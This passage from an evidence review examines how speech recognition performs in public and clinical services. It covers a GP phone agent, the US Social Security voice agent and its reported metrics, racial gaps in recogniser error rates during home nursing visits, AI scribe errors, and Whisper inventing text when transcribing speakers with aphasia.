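Many patients, particularly younger ones, told Healthwatch Doncaster that they preferred the automated system. They did not have to queue or ring at eight in the morning, and they could say what they needed without explaining themselves to a receptionist. According to Tech Times UK, Gleeson also said that Emma had sped up call handling overall, though some people did not want to give an AI system their personal details. The University of Sheffield's *Ey up, AI! Landmark study helps AI better understand accents and dialects* cites a survey in which 52% of UK residents were concerned that AI might struggle with their speech, though the survey measured people's expectations rather than their experiences.

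Human receptionists also fail some callers. In *The receptionist assumes it's a hoax call and hangs up*, published by Stamma, the British charity for people who stammer, a parent describes often reaching the front of the phone queue and being unable to get a word out. The receptionist took the silence for a hoax and hung up, so the parent had to wait until the next day to seek care for a sick daughter. Another patient told Stamma that they heard laughter at the other end, hung up and waited two weeks before going to a walk-in clinic, even though their health was getting worse.

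In a 2023 Stamma poll of more than 6,000 UK adults, 1.8% said that they stammered, which works out at about 75 adult patients for each surgery. Emma does not laugh at callers who stammer or leave them in a queue, growing more anxious as they wait. But software that treats a pause as the end of an answer cuts them off, just as the receptionist who hung up did. One of Stamma's respondents had given up ringing partly because "the auto machine doesn't understand me".

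A good receptionist can adapt during a call. In *Experiences of telephone communication with difficult to understand speech*, people in the UK with speech difficulties said that some telephone staff showed empathy and checked that they had understood, while a script constrained others. Many participants relied on their families to make calls. A fair test of Emma would compare it with the service the same patients had before, including unanswered calls and calls that relatives made for them.

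People who speak little English might gain the most from such a comparison. For *Barriers to accessing Primary Care Services for Rotherham residents*, Healthwatch Rotherham surveyed 37 people whose first language was not English. Many had difficulty communicating with surgery receptionists, and some could not get an appointment as a result. Interpreters were often unavailable, and respondents felt that staff rushed them.

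QuantumLoopAI says that Emma supports 17 languages besides English. A patient could describe a problem and hear any safety advice in their own language, and the surgery would receive the request in English. At present, a relative often rings for the patient. The relative may not know the patient's medical history or may get details wrong, and the patient may not want them to know about an illness. Healthwatch Doncaster calls the language function the biggest opportunity it found.

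The function also adds a risk that English-language calls do not carry, because the doctor would be reading a machine translation of a machine transcript. Healthwatch Doncaster nevertheless imagines the doctor seeing what the patient said "in your own words". If the recogniser got a symptom wrong, the translation could still be fluent English, and staff who did not speak the patient's language could not check it against a recording. Neither Healthwatch Doncaster nor the press coverage reports any test of these calls' accuracy. At one surgery that Healthwatch Doncaster spoke to, nobody knew of a patient who had used the function.

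## The voice agent on the US Social Security telephone lines

The US Social Security Administration (2026), or SSA, pays retirement, disability and survivors' benefits to 75 million people. In April 2025 it put a voice agent on its national telephone number, and then extended it to its local offices' lines. SSA now reports that automation handles 40% of calls. Specialists who help people claim disability benefits say the agent often misunderstands callers, and one described a client who could not get past it because of a speech disability. No published figure shows how often this happens.

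### How SSA introduced the system

A virtual operator asks callers to the national number, "How can I help you today?" They reply in their own words, and the system either gives an answer or puts them in the queue for a member of staff. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit of the national number by SSA's inspector general, describes a chatbot with responses to 74 frequently asked questions. Callers can also use automated services to order a replacement Medicare card or check the status of a claim.

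SSA had worked on such a chatbot before 2025 but held it back. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF Health News that the team first wanted to clean up the policy and regulation data the chatbot relied on, so that its answers would be accurate and consistent (*Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*). In her view, the new leadership chose to "go fast and fix it later". SSA did not respond to KFF Health News's questions.

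Four opposition senators, Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren, Kirsten Gillibrand and Bernie Sanders, complained about the launch in a letter to SSA's commissioner dated 24 June 2025 and published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025). They cited reports that SSA had done only limited pilot testing. Constituents and advocates had told them that some callers asked one question and heard the answer to another, and that the system ended some calls too early. The senators asked how the chatbot determines that it has answered a question before it hangs up, and how SSA had measured its performance before extending it to local offices.

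In April 2025 the Social Security Administration (2025) said that automation was handling about 30% of calls. The figure was nearly 41% by July, according to KFF Health News, and about 31% in September, according to SSA data in *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, an article from AARP, the American organisation for older people. SSA gave 40% for the whole of fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, in a release relayed as *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). These percentages appear to include all automated services, so the chatbot's own share is unknown.

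The 40% figure in the Social Security Administration's (SSA) announcements also seems to leave out callers who got no service. From October 2025 to April 2026, automation handled 27% of the calls that reached the national number and 18% of those to local offices, according to an SSA table sent to Congress. As a share of the calls that SSA counts as served, the figures were 37% and 33%, much closer to the announced 40%.

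### "The right words"

*In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the voice agent is like to use. It draws on video interviews with 52 lawyers, paralegals and benefits specialists at 32 organisations, which together represent more than 8,000 disability claimants. The researchers conducted the interviews between July and September 2025, while SSA was still extending the system to local offices, and asked each person whether a problem was new or had existed before that year.

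All the interviewees had difficulty with the new telephone system. A paralegal in the Kansas City region said the local offices' old "press one for" menu had been annoying but quick, and the AI assistant was far less accessible. An attorney in the New York region said that "if you can't tell the AI the right words", you don't reach a person.

Within a few weeks, many of the interviewees had learned which words to say, and how many times to repeat them, to reach staff. One attorney in the Chicago region then called the system "pretty manageable", although he had learned to avoid it rather than use it. Savin and colleagues don't give the keyword he used, but AARP advises callers to try "agent".

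A keyword, like the phrases that trigger a transfer from Emma, can help callers whose question the system cannot answer, but it is much less use to those whose speech the system cannot recognise. A benefits specialist in the Seattle region described a client with a speech disability who came to her office for help because the chatbot could not understand him. Savin and colleagues do not say what he was calling about or whether the delay cost him any money. His case shows that the voice agent can shut out a caller completely, but it is a single case and the account is second-hand.

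Savin and colleagues recommend letting callers bypass the AI through either a traditional menu or a clear route to staff. Pressing a key requires no speech recognition, so a menu would suit many people with speech disabilities. But John McGing, a former SSA employee who rang on behalf of his son, told KFF Health News that when he pressed a key, "it didn't do anything".

The interviewees were not a random sample. Most came through national email lists for benefits advocates, where people with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer, and 18 of the 32 interviews were in the Chicago and Philadelphia regions. The voice agent has changed since the interviews. Kristen Dama, a managing attorney at a legal aid organisation in Philadelphia, told AARP that the agent had improved dramatically since its launch, though clients still complained about it.

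### Claimants without a representative

Only a small percentage of disability claimants have a representative. Savin and colleagues interviewed no claimants, and they think their findings probably understate the difficulties of people who apply alone.

There are good reasons to agree. Representatives call SSA constantly, so they can try different words and tell their colleagues what works, while someone who calls twice a year has to start over each time. Representatives also know the names of the forms and decisions they are asking about, whereas some of Dama's clients don't know what to ask and need a trained person to help them explain the problem. When a call fails, representatives can look up some case information in an online system SSA provides for them.

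Claimants with psychiatric or cognitive disabilities may also be less able to keep trying. A benefits specialist in the Denver region had two clients with chronic suicidal thoughts who were ready to give up on their benefits because they could not reach anyone at SSA. The specialist was talking about SSA's processes in general, not the voice agent, but a system that works only for callers who persist will tend to exclude people like these clients.

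On the other hand, representatives tend to call about difficult cases, which a set of 74 answers is unlikely to cover. A person who only wants to know where the nearest office is may get the right answer immediately. The interviews may therefore overstate how often the voice agent fails on ordinary calls. They may also understate what happens to unrepresented claimants with complicated problems, who may lack the kind of office where the man in the Seattle region could ask for help.

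### Answer times and "handled" calls

SSA reports that its average speed of answer on the national number was 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026, compared with 28 minutes in fiscal 2024, and reached 0.6 minutes in July 2026. It also reports that no caller got a busy signal in the last six months of the fiscal year.

The table below compares October to April of fiscal 2024, before the voice agent, with the same months of fiscal 2026, using figures SSA sent to Congress. The last column is what remains after subtracting the calls that SSA counts as served.

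| Line and fiscal year | Calls received | Served by staff | Served by automation | Not served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National number, 2024 | 48.2 million | 34% | 14% | 52% |
| National number, 2026 | 48.3 million | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Local offices, 2024 | 33.5 million | 44% | None recorded | 56% |
| Local offices, 2026 | 32.1 million | 37% | 18% | 46% |

On the national number, staff and automation each served more callers than before. This improvement counts against the idea that SSA has simply used automation to keep callers from reaching staff. At local offices, however, the share of calls that reached staff fell, and nearly half of all calls still went unserved. The interviewees preferred to ring local offices because staff there had the details of their clients' cases.

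The table omits fiscal 2025 because SSA's count of automated calls was wrong for part of that year. Until April 2025, the agency counted each automated response instead of each call, so a person who asked about a replacement card and then about an office's location was counted as two calls. The 2024 figure for automation is also doubtful. It averages nearly a million calls a month, but the average in the audit is about 300,000.

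The average speed of answer understates how long callers wait to speak to someone. When the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers to ring the caller back, and SSA counts anyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes. In fiscal 2025 staff served 23.8 million callers by ringing them back and 9.3 million who had stayed on the line. In September 2025 the average speed of answer was 7 minutes, but callers who stayed on the line waited an average of 19 minutes, and those who chose a callback waited an average of 62.

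The gap had been wider in June, when the average speed of answer was 13.3 minutes but people who stayed on the line waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). SSA's announcements for 2026 give no callback times, so an average of 0.6 minutes could mean that hardly anyone needed a callback that month, or that many people accepted one and were counted as waiting zero minutes.

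SSA counts a call as handled by automation if the automated system served the caller and did not pass them to staff. It counts a call as abandoned in the automated system only if the caller hung up before giving a response or completing a task. There were 3.8 million such abandoned calls between May and September 2025. These definitions imply that a call would count as handled if the caller asked a question, heard an irrelevant answer and hung up in frustration. A call that the system ended too soon would apparently count as handled too. Emma's failed calls in South Yorkshire counted as answered in much the same way.

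In fiscal 2025, 87% of callers who answered SSA's survey said that the agency had solved their problem on the first contact. But SSA offers the survey only to people who have spoken to an employee, so the result excludes calls that automation handled alone. SSA collects comments on those calls through its website, which people who call because they have no internet access are unlikely to use. The Social Security Administration (2026) therefore had little basis for claiming in January that 90% of calls were "resolved" through self-service or callbacks.

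Suppose a woman with slurred speech rings about a letter demanding repayment of a benefit. The system misrecognises her words, explains how to apply for retirement benefits and ends the call. She rings again, manages to say "agent" and accepts a callback, which comes two hours later. SSA would count two callers as served, one by automation and one by staff, and record an average speed of answer of zero.

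The inspector general concluded that the published figures were accurate, as SSA announced in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). The auditors recalculated the figures from SSA's telephone data and got the same results, but this does not show that callers got the help they rang for. SSA's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* also lists serving more telephone customers through self-service as a formal goal, so a rise in handled calls counts as progress whether or not the answers helped callers.

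### Misrecognition and other reasons for failure

Critics of the telephone service often describe misrecognition, canned answers, rerouted calls and staff cuts together, but a better speech recogniser would help only with misrecognition.

The clearest case of misrecognition involves the man with a speech disability. Savin and colleagues also report that the system often misinterprets what callers say they want. As with the smart speaker in Harrington's study, the system may have misrecognised the words, or recognised them correctly but failed to match them to an answer.

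Many of the other complaints seem to be more about a lack of answers. McGing wanted to know how to prevent overpayments that SSA might later reclaim, but he heard stock replies to general questions. AARP called the national number about 25 times and found that the bot could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and confused retirement benefits with a separate benefit for people on low incomes. When AARP's caller asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot recommended SSA's website without addressing the question. When the caller repeated the question in the same words, the bot gave a different reply, mostly about how to apply.

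Some failures could have come from either a speech recognition error or a correct transcript matched to the wrong answers. For example, when one of Dama's clients asked whether SSA had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, the bot talked about railway pensions and domestic partnerships.

Callers who got past the voice agent could still be rerouted. The new telephone system sent calls from busy local offices to quieter ones, where staff could see only part of the caller's file. An attorney in the Philadelphia region waited 45 minutes to an hour for one office but reached another, whose staff told her to call the first office again, which was taking no more calls that day. A specialist in the Seattle region said it was now easy to reach a human, but "They just can't help you." SSA gave staff wider access to files in August 2025, though some interviewees later said the problem persisted.

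Staff cuts make all these failures harder to fix, because callers who give up on the voice agent depend on a smaller workforce. SSA's permanent full-time staff fell from 56,645 in fiscal 2024 to 48,430 in April 2026. In the administration's first year, the agency lost nearly 1,300 of the employees who deal with visitors and callers, according to the think tank CBPP (2026).

Staffing also complicates the claim that automation shortened the waits. In July 2025 SSA began assigning about 1,000 local office employees a day to the national number, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. The voice agent had been running since April, so the extra people are more likely to have caused that sudden fall. These employees did none of their usual work while they answered the national number. SSA's managers told the auditors that they had seen no major problems at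 local offices, but the auditors did not check this claim.

AARP's account of Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old who lived in a remote town in Alaska, shows how easily speech recognition errors can be confused with other causes of harm. Her benefit payments stopped after she closed her old bank account. She could not reach anyone by telephone, the callback she requested never came, and SSA's website locked her out because it did not recognise her middle initial. A senator's office eventually solved the problem. Going without her payments was an allocative harm, but nothing in AARP's account suggests that the voice agent misheard her.

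### No error rates for any group of callers

Neither SSA's published figures nor the inspector general's audit includes an error rate for the recogniser, overall or for any group of callers. Savin and colleagues' findings about the chatbot concern people with speech, hearing, cognitive or psychiatric disabilities, not people with particular dialects or accents. Audits of other recognisers give good reason to expect more errors with speakers of African American English and some second-language speakers, but the size of any gap would depend on the recogniser and how SSA has set it up.

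SSA could start to find out with the information it already has. It told the auditors that it routinely reviews transcripts of callers' conversations with the automated system. Reviewers would also need to listen to a sample of the calls, since a misrecognition may not be apparent from the transcript alone. SSA could count how many callers ring back within a day or two after automation supposedly handled their call. To compare groups, it would need to know something about how the callers speak. Its files on some disability claimants may already contain medical evidence of a stroke or another condition that affects speech, but using those files to test a telephone system would need strict privacy safeguards.

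## Transcribing Black and white patients in home nursing visits

SSA publishes no error rates for different groups of callers, but researchers have measured them for patients talking to nurses. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested four recognisers on recordings of nurses visiting patients at home in New York. The most accurate, Amazon's general-purpose system, had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. Because these rates come from only ten people, they are good evidence that the recognisers struggled with conversations of this kind, but weaker evidence of the size of the racial gap.

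### Ten patients and 860 utterances

The nurses worked for VNS Health, a large non-profit home care provider. They recorded 47 patients, including 16 Black and 19 white patients with an average age of 68. The nurse and the patient each wore a wireless microphone that recorded on its own channel, so the sound was probably clearer than on a telephone call. Patients had to speak English well and manage a conversation without a carer's help, which excluded some of the people whose speech might be hardest for a recogniser to transcribe.

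The researchers needed accurate transcripts to compare with the speech recognition output. Outside transcription services had a word error rate of 14%, so two research assistants with healthcare backgrounds did the transcription instead. They wrote down every word, including each "um" and repetition, and a third person checked 30% of their work.

They did this for only ten recordings, the longest from five Black and five white patients who talked a lot and had little background noise. These contain 860 patient utterances, 475 from Black patients and 385 from white patients. The paper's abstract mentions 35 patients alongside the 860 utterances, which makes the sample look larger than it was.

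### Error rates for each recogniser

The table gives median word error rates.

| Recogniser | All patients | Black patients | White patients | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Transcribe (general) | 39% | 50% | 33% | 17 |
| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 47% | 54% | 37% | 17 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 73% | 75% | 72% | 3 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 91% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

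In their review, Alabbad and Alhoshan accurately quote the paper's 50% and 33% figures. The differences were statistically significant for the two Amazon systems but not for Whisper. Alabbad and Alhoshan suggest that Whisper's design and training data may interact differently with dialect. But Whisper performed so badly for both groups that its small gap is not evidence of fairness.

The same version of Whisper had error rates of 22% and 34% on the Scottish calls about debt and housing, so something other than word recognition may have raised the figure here. The researchers wanted only the patients' words, and used software to separate them from the nurses'. If the software attributed a patient's words to the nurse, they counted as errors even when they had been transcribed correctly. Zolnoori and colleagues say this often happened in fast or overlapping exchanges. Such mistakes matter in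 a clinical service, because "I stopped taking it" means something different if the nurse appears to have said it, but counting them means that the error rates do not measure recognition alone.

Zolnoori and colleagues attribute the racial gap to a lack of diversity in the training data, but their study could not test this explanation. They did not record how much African American English each patient used, and they did not match the groups for age or illness. One participant had cerebrovascular disease and two had chronic lung disease, either of which can affect speech. With five people in each group, one unusual voice could change the result considerably. The gap is in the same direction as in the larger 2020 audit of five commercial systems, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

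### Short answers, emotions and names

Short utterances had the highest error rates. Amazon's general system had an average error rate of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words, 51% on those of 5 to 11 words and 37% on longer ones. Mistakes in separating the speakers caused much of the high error rate on short utterances. Black and white patients' utterances both averaged about 13 words, so average length does not explain the racial gap.

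Speech recognition may be especially prone to errors on patients' answers because of how patients speak in consultations. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), a study of clinical interviews in Indian languages, points out that clinicians tend to speak in longer, well-organised statements, while patients often give brief and uncertain replies. A recogniser could therefore be accurate across a consultation as a whole and still miss much of what the patient said.

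Zolnoori and colleagues also compared the automatic transcripts with their own using a program that counts words in categories such as emotion, time and negation. The general Amazon system produced too many words expressing positive emotion, negative emotion and risk, and too few negations and references to the future. These distortions were mostly larger for Black patients, though the distortion in words about social relationships was slightly larger for white patients. The medical system, unlike the general one, tended to produce too many negations.

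Counting words in this way can miss errors. If a recogniser drops "not" from one sentence and inserts it in another, the total is correct but both sentences have the wrong meaning.

The evidence on hesitations is too contradictory to support a safe conclusion about race. Hesitations matter to clinicians because frequent "ums" and repetitions can be signs of cognitive impairment. The paper's results section reports higher error rates on filler words for Black patients, but its discussion states that the systems handled fillers and repetitions better in Black patients' speech. Atiku and colleagues repeat only the first claim in their review.

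Both Amazon systems often got names wrong. Of the 21 medical names the patients used, such as "Tylenol" and "Xanax", the general system got 13 wrong and the medical system 10. Of 52 other names, such as "Sandy" and "Pennsylvania", the general system got 28 wrong and the medical system 33. Error rates on names were higher for white patients, whereas overall they were higher for Black patients, though the numbers of names are small.

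### Why the medical system did worse overall

The medical system's advantage on medical names was only three names, and it made more errors overall. Zolnoori and colleagues think it did worse overall because Amazon trained it on the language of health professionals, whereas patients talk to nurses in everyday language.

A newer paper, *MedWER* (Behling, 2026), found the same pattern in MedASR, a recogniser trained on doctors' dictation. On recordings of accented English full of drug names, MedASR got 18.6% of medical terms wrong, while the best general recogniser got 30.6% wrong. On mock consultations, MedASR's overall word error rate was 42.8%, compared with 19.1% for a small version of Whisper, and it was no better than Whisper on medical terms.

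Medical terms made up only 2.7% of the words in those consultations, so Behling scores them separately and treats each term as a unit. If a recogniser writes "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine", a different type of insulin, it gets no credit for the word "insulin". But Behling tested only the doctors' speech. A clinic that chose a medical recogniser based on these scores could find that it transcribes staff more accurately than patients.

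### From a transcript to a risk score, a note or a missed symptom

Zolnoori and colleagues wanted transcripts partly to predict which patients would soon need hospital care. Columbia Nursing's *Study Reveals the Role of Verbal Cues in Home Health Care* describes a model the team built for this from 126 recorded visits to 47 patients. Adding features of the conversation to the patients' records improved the model by 26%. Long silences and expressions of sadness and anxiety were signs of high risk.

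A recogniser that adds words of negative emotion could therefore make a patient seem at higher risk, while one that omits them could hide a patient who needs help. This is an inference, because the researchers observed that automatic transcripts distorted emotional words, more so for Black patients, but did not calculate risk scores from those transcripts. Transcription errors might not affect measurements of silence, since software can take these from the audio.

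The model needs more testing. AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, gives it a score of 0.997 on a scale where 1 means it ranks every high-risk patient above every low-risk one. Only eight of the 47 patients later needed emergency or hospital care, so the model may perform much worse with new patients.

The home nursing study also stopped before anyone wrote a clinical note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the record, in simulated English and Spanish consultations. The scribes copied interpreters' mistakes into the notes. A speech recogniser's mistakes could also reach the notes this way, although the software might correct some of them from context.

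A transcription error leads to a missed symptom only if something else also goes wrong, because the nurse was in the room and heard what the patient said. The danger is greater if the nurse relies on the draft instead of memory, or if a colleague who was not at the visit reads it later. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites cases in which AI-written notes left out symptoms that mattered for safety. It also argues that such omissions could spread to prediction tools that use the notes, but it does not measure this. Atiku and colleagues found little research linking recognition errors to patient harm or wrong diagnoses.

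### Drug names, negation and short answers in newer studies

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied a scribe used in 50,123 consultations in a large US hospital system. Doctors left written comments on only 467 of them. Of the 390 comments related to safety, the largest group, 72, concerned medicines, including misspelt names and wrong doses. Another 37 concerned confusion over who had said something or who was present, which is similar to the problem of separating nurse and patient.

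These figures do not give an error rate. Only 55 of the 470 doctors left any comments, and one of them left 151. Doctors may also correct a note without reporting the mistake. In a separate survey, some doctors said scribes reduced the errors that came from typing while listening.

Ontario found similar faults when choosing AI scribes for doctors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) says that evaluators found inaccurate notes from most of the suppliers the province later approved. According to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, 12 of the 20 approved scribes recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details about mental health. The mistakes included wrong names for prescription medicines.

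*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and found no errors in names or numbers, though all six left words out. Whether a test finds errors in names probably depends on which drugs are mentioned. In one study that Atiku and colleagues reviewed, recognisers almost never correctly transcribed "metoprolol succinate", a heart medicine.

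A lost or added negation can be harder to notice than a strange drug name. Ellis and colleagues give the example of "there is some extra bleeding" becoming "there isn't some extra bleeding". Their study cannot show how often this happens, because they left out every remark that the recogniser transcribed perfectly. The clinicians judged most of the remaining errors harmless.

Atiku and colleagues also found that recognisers tended to drop short replies such as "don't know" and "can't do". In a psychiatric study they reviewed, the recogniser missed about one in five terms related to depression and did even worse with remarks about self-harm.

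### Few results by patient group

Dai, Ellis and Behling do not report results by patients' race, dialect or accent. The Auditor General found that nobody had comprehensively evaluated whether the suppliers' AI scribes reduced the risk of bias. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, most published evaluations of AI scribes have involved English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations.

The studies that compare groups have mixed results. *Accents Still Confuse AI* found that two versions of Whisper made significantly more errors when non-native speakers read clinical texts aloud. TechTarget reports a test in which AI scribes were less consistent than human clinicians in scenarios with non-native speakers, background noise or face masks.

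Two studies of the finished summaries are more reassuring about some groups. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, summary quality did not differ by patients' age, background or education, but was lower when patients switched between languages. In *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, which used simulations, accent did not significantly change the total number of errors. Recognition was almost perfect for speech affected by a cleft palate, but much less accurate for phonological impairment, in which a speaker has difficulty with the sound patterns of the language.

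Summaries can be equally accurate for two groups even when the transcripts are not, because a summary leaves out most of what people say and a language model can correct some mistakes. Two groups can also have the same total number of errors when one group's errors are more serious. None of these newer comparisons is between Black and white patients, so they do not show whether the gap in the home nursing recordings would persist in a finished note.

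Suppliers could provide much of the missing evidence. Maxim Topaz, who worked on both the home nursing study and the prediction model, told Medical Economics (2025) that clinicians should require accuracy figures broken down by race, ethnicity, first language and accent. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, argue that audits should continue after a scribe is in use, just as medicines are monitored after they go on sale.

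## Invented text in transcripts: Whisper and speakers with aphasia

Some hallucinations in transcripts are whole sentences that nobody said. Much of the evidence comes from tests of OpenAI's Whisper on the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. Aphasia makes it hard to find words and form sentences, and some types also affect understanding. Speakers may pause for several seconds mid-sentence. Many also find writing and typing difficult, so they have fewer alternatives when speech recognition fails. In tests in 2023, about 1% of Whisper's transcripts of short recordings contained invented text, and the rate was higher for speakers with aphasia than for those without.

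### How a pause can become a sentence

Whisper generates a transcript piece by piece, and each new piece depends on both the sound and the text so far. While someone is talking, the sound rules out most possible words. During a long pause, the recording may contain only a hum or passing traffic, so the earlier text has more influence on what comes next. Whisper can then continue the sentence with words that read naturally but that nobody said.

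Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, in *Careless Whisper* (2024), suggest that noise during pauses sets off hallucinations in roughly this way. Some of the invented text, such as "Thank you for watching!", also resembles the captions of online videos. The researchers link this resemblance to press reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos. But OpenAI did that to train GPT-4, a different model, so the reports do not show what Whisper was trained on.

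### Transcribing the same recordings twice

The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research collection in which people talk about their lives, retell fairy tales and describe pictures. Koenecke and colleagues used nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 Americans and cut it into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each. People with aphasia spoke 5,335 of these segments, and a control group without aphasia spoke the other 7,805.

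The researchers ran every segment through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, to find invented text. Invented passages usually changed between the two runs, while correctly transcribed speech stayed the same. For example, when one person said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter" in April and an instruction about egg wash in May. The researchers picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more than the speaker had said, then checked them by hand.

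The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Some appeared in only one run, so the rate for a single run was about 1.2%. Because the segments averaged only ten seconds, that is roughly four invented passages per hour of speech. The true number was probably higher, because the method missed any hallucination that came out the same in both runs, and the researchers did not count transcripts that switched into another language.

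Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap was slightly wider, at 1.8% against 1.1%, between people of similar age, gender, race and education. Aphasia therefore raised the risk, but most of the people whose transcripts might contain invented text do not have it.

Pauses probably explain part of the gap. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the control group. Segments with a higher proportion of silence were more likely to produce hallucinations, even after the researchers adjusted for the speaker's age, education and other characteristics. Within each group, however, the proportion of silence differed little between segments with and without hallucinations. Among speakers with aphasia, it averaged 42% in segments with hallucinations and 41% in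 those without.

### The 38% judged harmful

The researchers sorted the invented text by the harm it might do. The table gives each category's share of the 312 transcripts that contained hallucinations across the two runs.

| Category | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 19% | Killing or injury, sexual remarks, stereotypes about groups of people |
| Inaccurate associations | 13% | Made-up names, places, relationships and health conditions |
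| False authority | 8% | Phrases from online videos, thanks to viewers, links to websites |

Some transcripts fell into more than one category, and 38% fell into at least one. Many of the rest repeated a few words in a loop, which could confuse a reader but often did not change the meaning.

The 38% figure describes the text, and the study did not follow what happened to the people whose speech Whisper transcribed. The risk also depends on who reads the transcript. A nurse would probably ignore a line thanking viewers, but a made-up illness could end up in a patient's notes. In a child protection record, an invented remark about violence could be at least as serious.

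### An audit of six systems

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used AphasiaBank to compare Whisper with five other commercial recognisers. All five researchers, including Koenecke, had worked on the earlier study. This time they treated everything a person said between the interviewer's questions as one segment, which gave 4,342 segments from 321 people with aphasia and 1,843 from 216 people without it. The transcripts date from October 2023.

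| Recogniser | Word error rate, control group | Word error rate, speakers with aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 6% | 12% |
| Google Chirp | 7% | 13% |
| OpenAI Whisper | 6% | 14% |
| Amazon | 8% | 16% |
| Microsoft Azure | 9% | 17% |
| AssemblyAI | 8% | 17% |

All six systems made more errors with speakers who had aphasia than with speakers who did not. When the researchers matched the two groups on age, gender, race, education, background noise and the number of words in each segment, the gap shrank to between one and five percentage points but remained statistically significant. However, people with severe aphasia tend to say fewer words at a time, so matching on the number of words probably excluded many of the speakers whose speech the systems transcribe worst.

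Even these results depended on changing some products' settings. Microsoft's default setting stopped transcribing during long pauses, which gave it an error rate of 79%, and Google's default model often returned nothing at all. The researchers switched Microsoft to a continuous setting and Google to a newer model. A clinic using the defaults would have had much worse results than those in the table.

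Mei and colleagues argue that audits of speech recognition commonly make three mistakes: they clean up the text in only one way, compare groups that are too broad, and rely on word error rate alone.

Before counting errors, an auditor has to decide whether the correct transcript should include every "um", broken-off word and repetition. Most of the six recognisers leave out "um" by default, so each "um" counts as a missed word if the correct transcript keeps it. Scored on the same output, Rev AI had the worst average error rate for speakers with aphasia (78% per segment) when every hesitation was kept, and the best (19%) when hesitations and repetitions were removed.

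The researchers asked people with aphasia how they would want their speech transcribed. All six who answered preferred the cleanest version, which turns a sentence full of false starts into "He wanted to, they were having a ball". The researchers therefore used that version for their main results. Six people cannot represent everyone with aphasia, and some said a fuller transcript would help them follow their progress in speech therapy. A doctor diagnosing aphasia might also need the hesitations.

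An average for everyone with aphasia hides large differences between types. Across the six systems, the error rate was 13% for people with fluent aphasia, who speak in sentences but with wrong words or sounds, and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia, who speak in short, effortful phrases. It was 31% for people with global aphasia, the most severe type. Whisper ranked third for people with anomic aphasia, a milder type, but last for those with global aphasia. A stroke ward that relied on an overall ranking could therefore choose the wrong product. However, the results for global aphasia are uncertain because only 12 speakers had it.

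The researchers also found higher error rates for African American speakers than for white speakers, and for men with aphasia than for women with aphasia. The gap between men and women was wider among people with non-fluent aphasia. After adjusting for the other factors, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a recording that was silent was associated with about two more errors per hundred words.

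Invented text and harmless repetitions both raise the word error rate, so the rate alone doesn't measure how much text was invented. Mei and colleagues therefore searched for hallucinations separately. They found 56, all in Whisper's transcripts, and 53 of these came from speakers with aphasia. The gap between these speakers and the control group is much wider than in the earlier study, but the search may have exaggerated it. The researchers checked by hand only the 1,198 transcripts that scored worst on a set of automatic measures. An invented sentence has less effect on the score of a long, otherwise accurate transcript, and the control group's segments were longer and more accurate, so the search may have missed more of their hallucinations.

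Most of the 56 would also have been easy to notice. In 35, Whisper had switched into another language, and 16 contained text from video captions or websites. Only two continued the speaker's sentence in a plausible way. The audit is good evidence that Whisper still invented text in October 2023, but it found few examples of the kind most likely to mislead a reader.

In February 2024 the researchers altered 241 of the recordings to see what would trigger hallucinations. Adding noise throughout a recording or cutting it off mid-sentence produced significantly more hallucinations, but adding ten seconds of silence at the start did not. This fits the idea that Whisper turns background noise into words, and suggests that silence alone may not be enough to trigger hallucinations. Whisper produced more hallucinations for speakers with aphasia than for the control group (85 against 65), but the difference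 was not statistically significant under any condition.

### Changes since 2023

OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023. In December, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 problem segments, and only 12 still produced hallucinations, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Invented text varies from run to run, so chance could explain some of the fall, but it cannot explain most of it, because 125 of the segments had produced hallucinations in both earlier runs. In a random sample of 250 segments from the full set, the researchers found one new hallucination.

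After the update, added words still made up half of Whisper-large-v3's errors in Ginjala and colleagues' test on Indian-accented English, so invented text also affects people without speech or language disorders.

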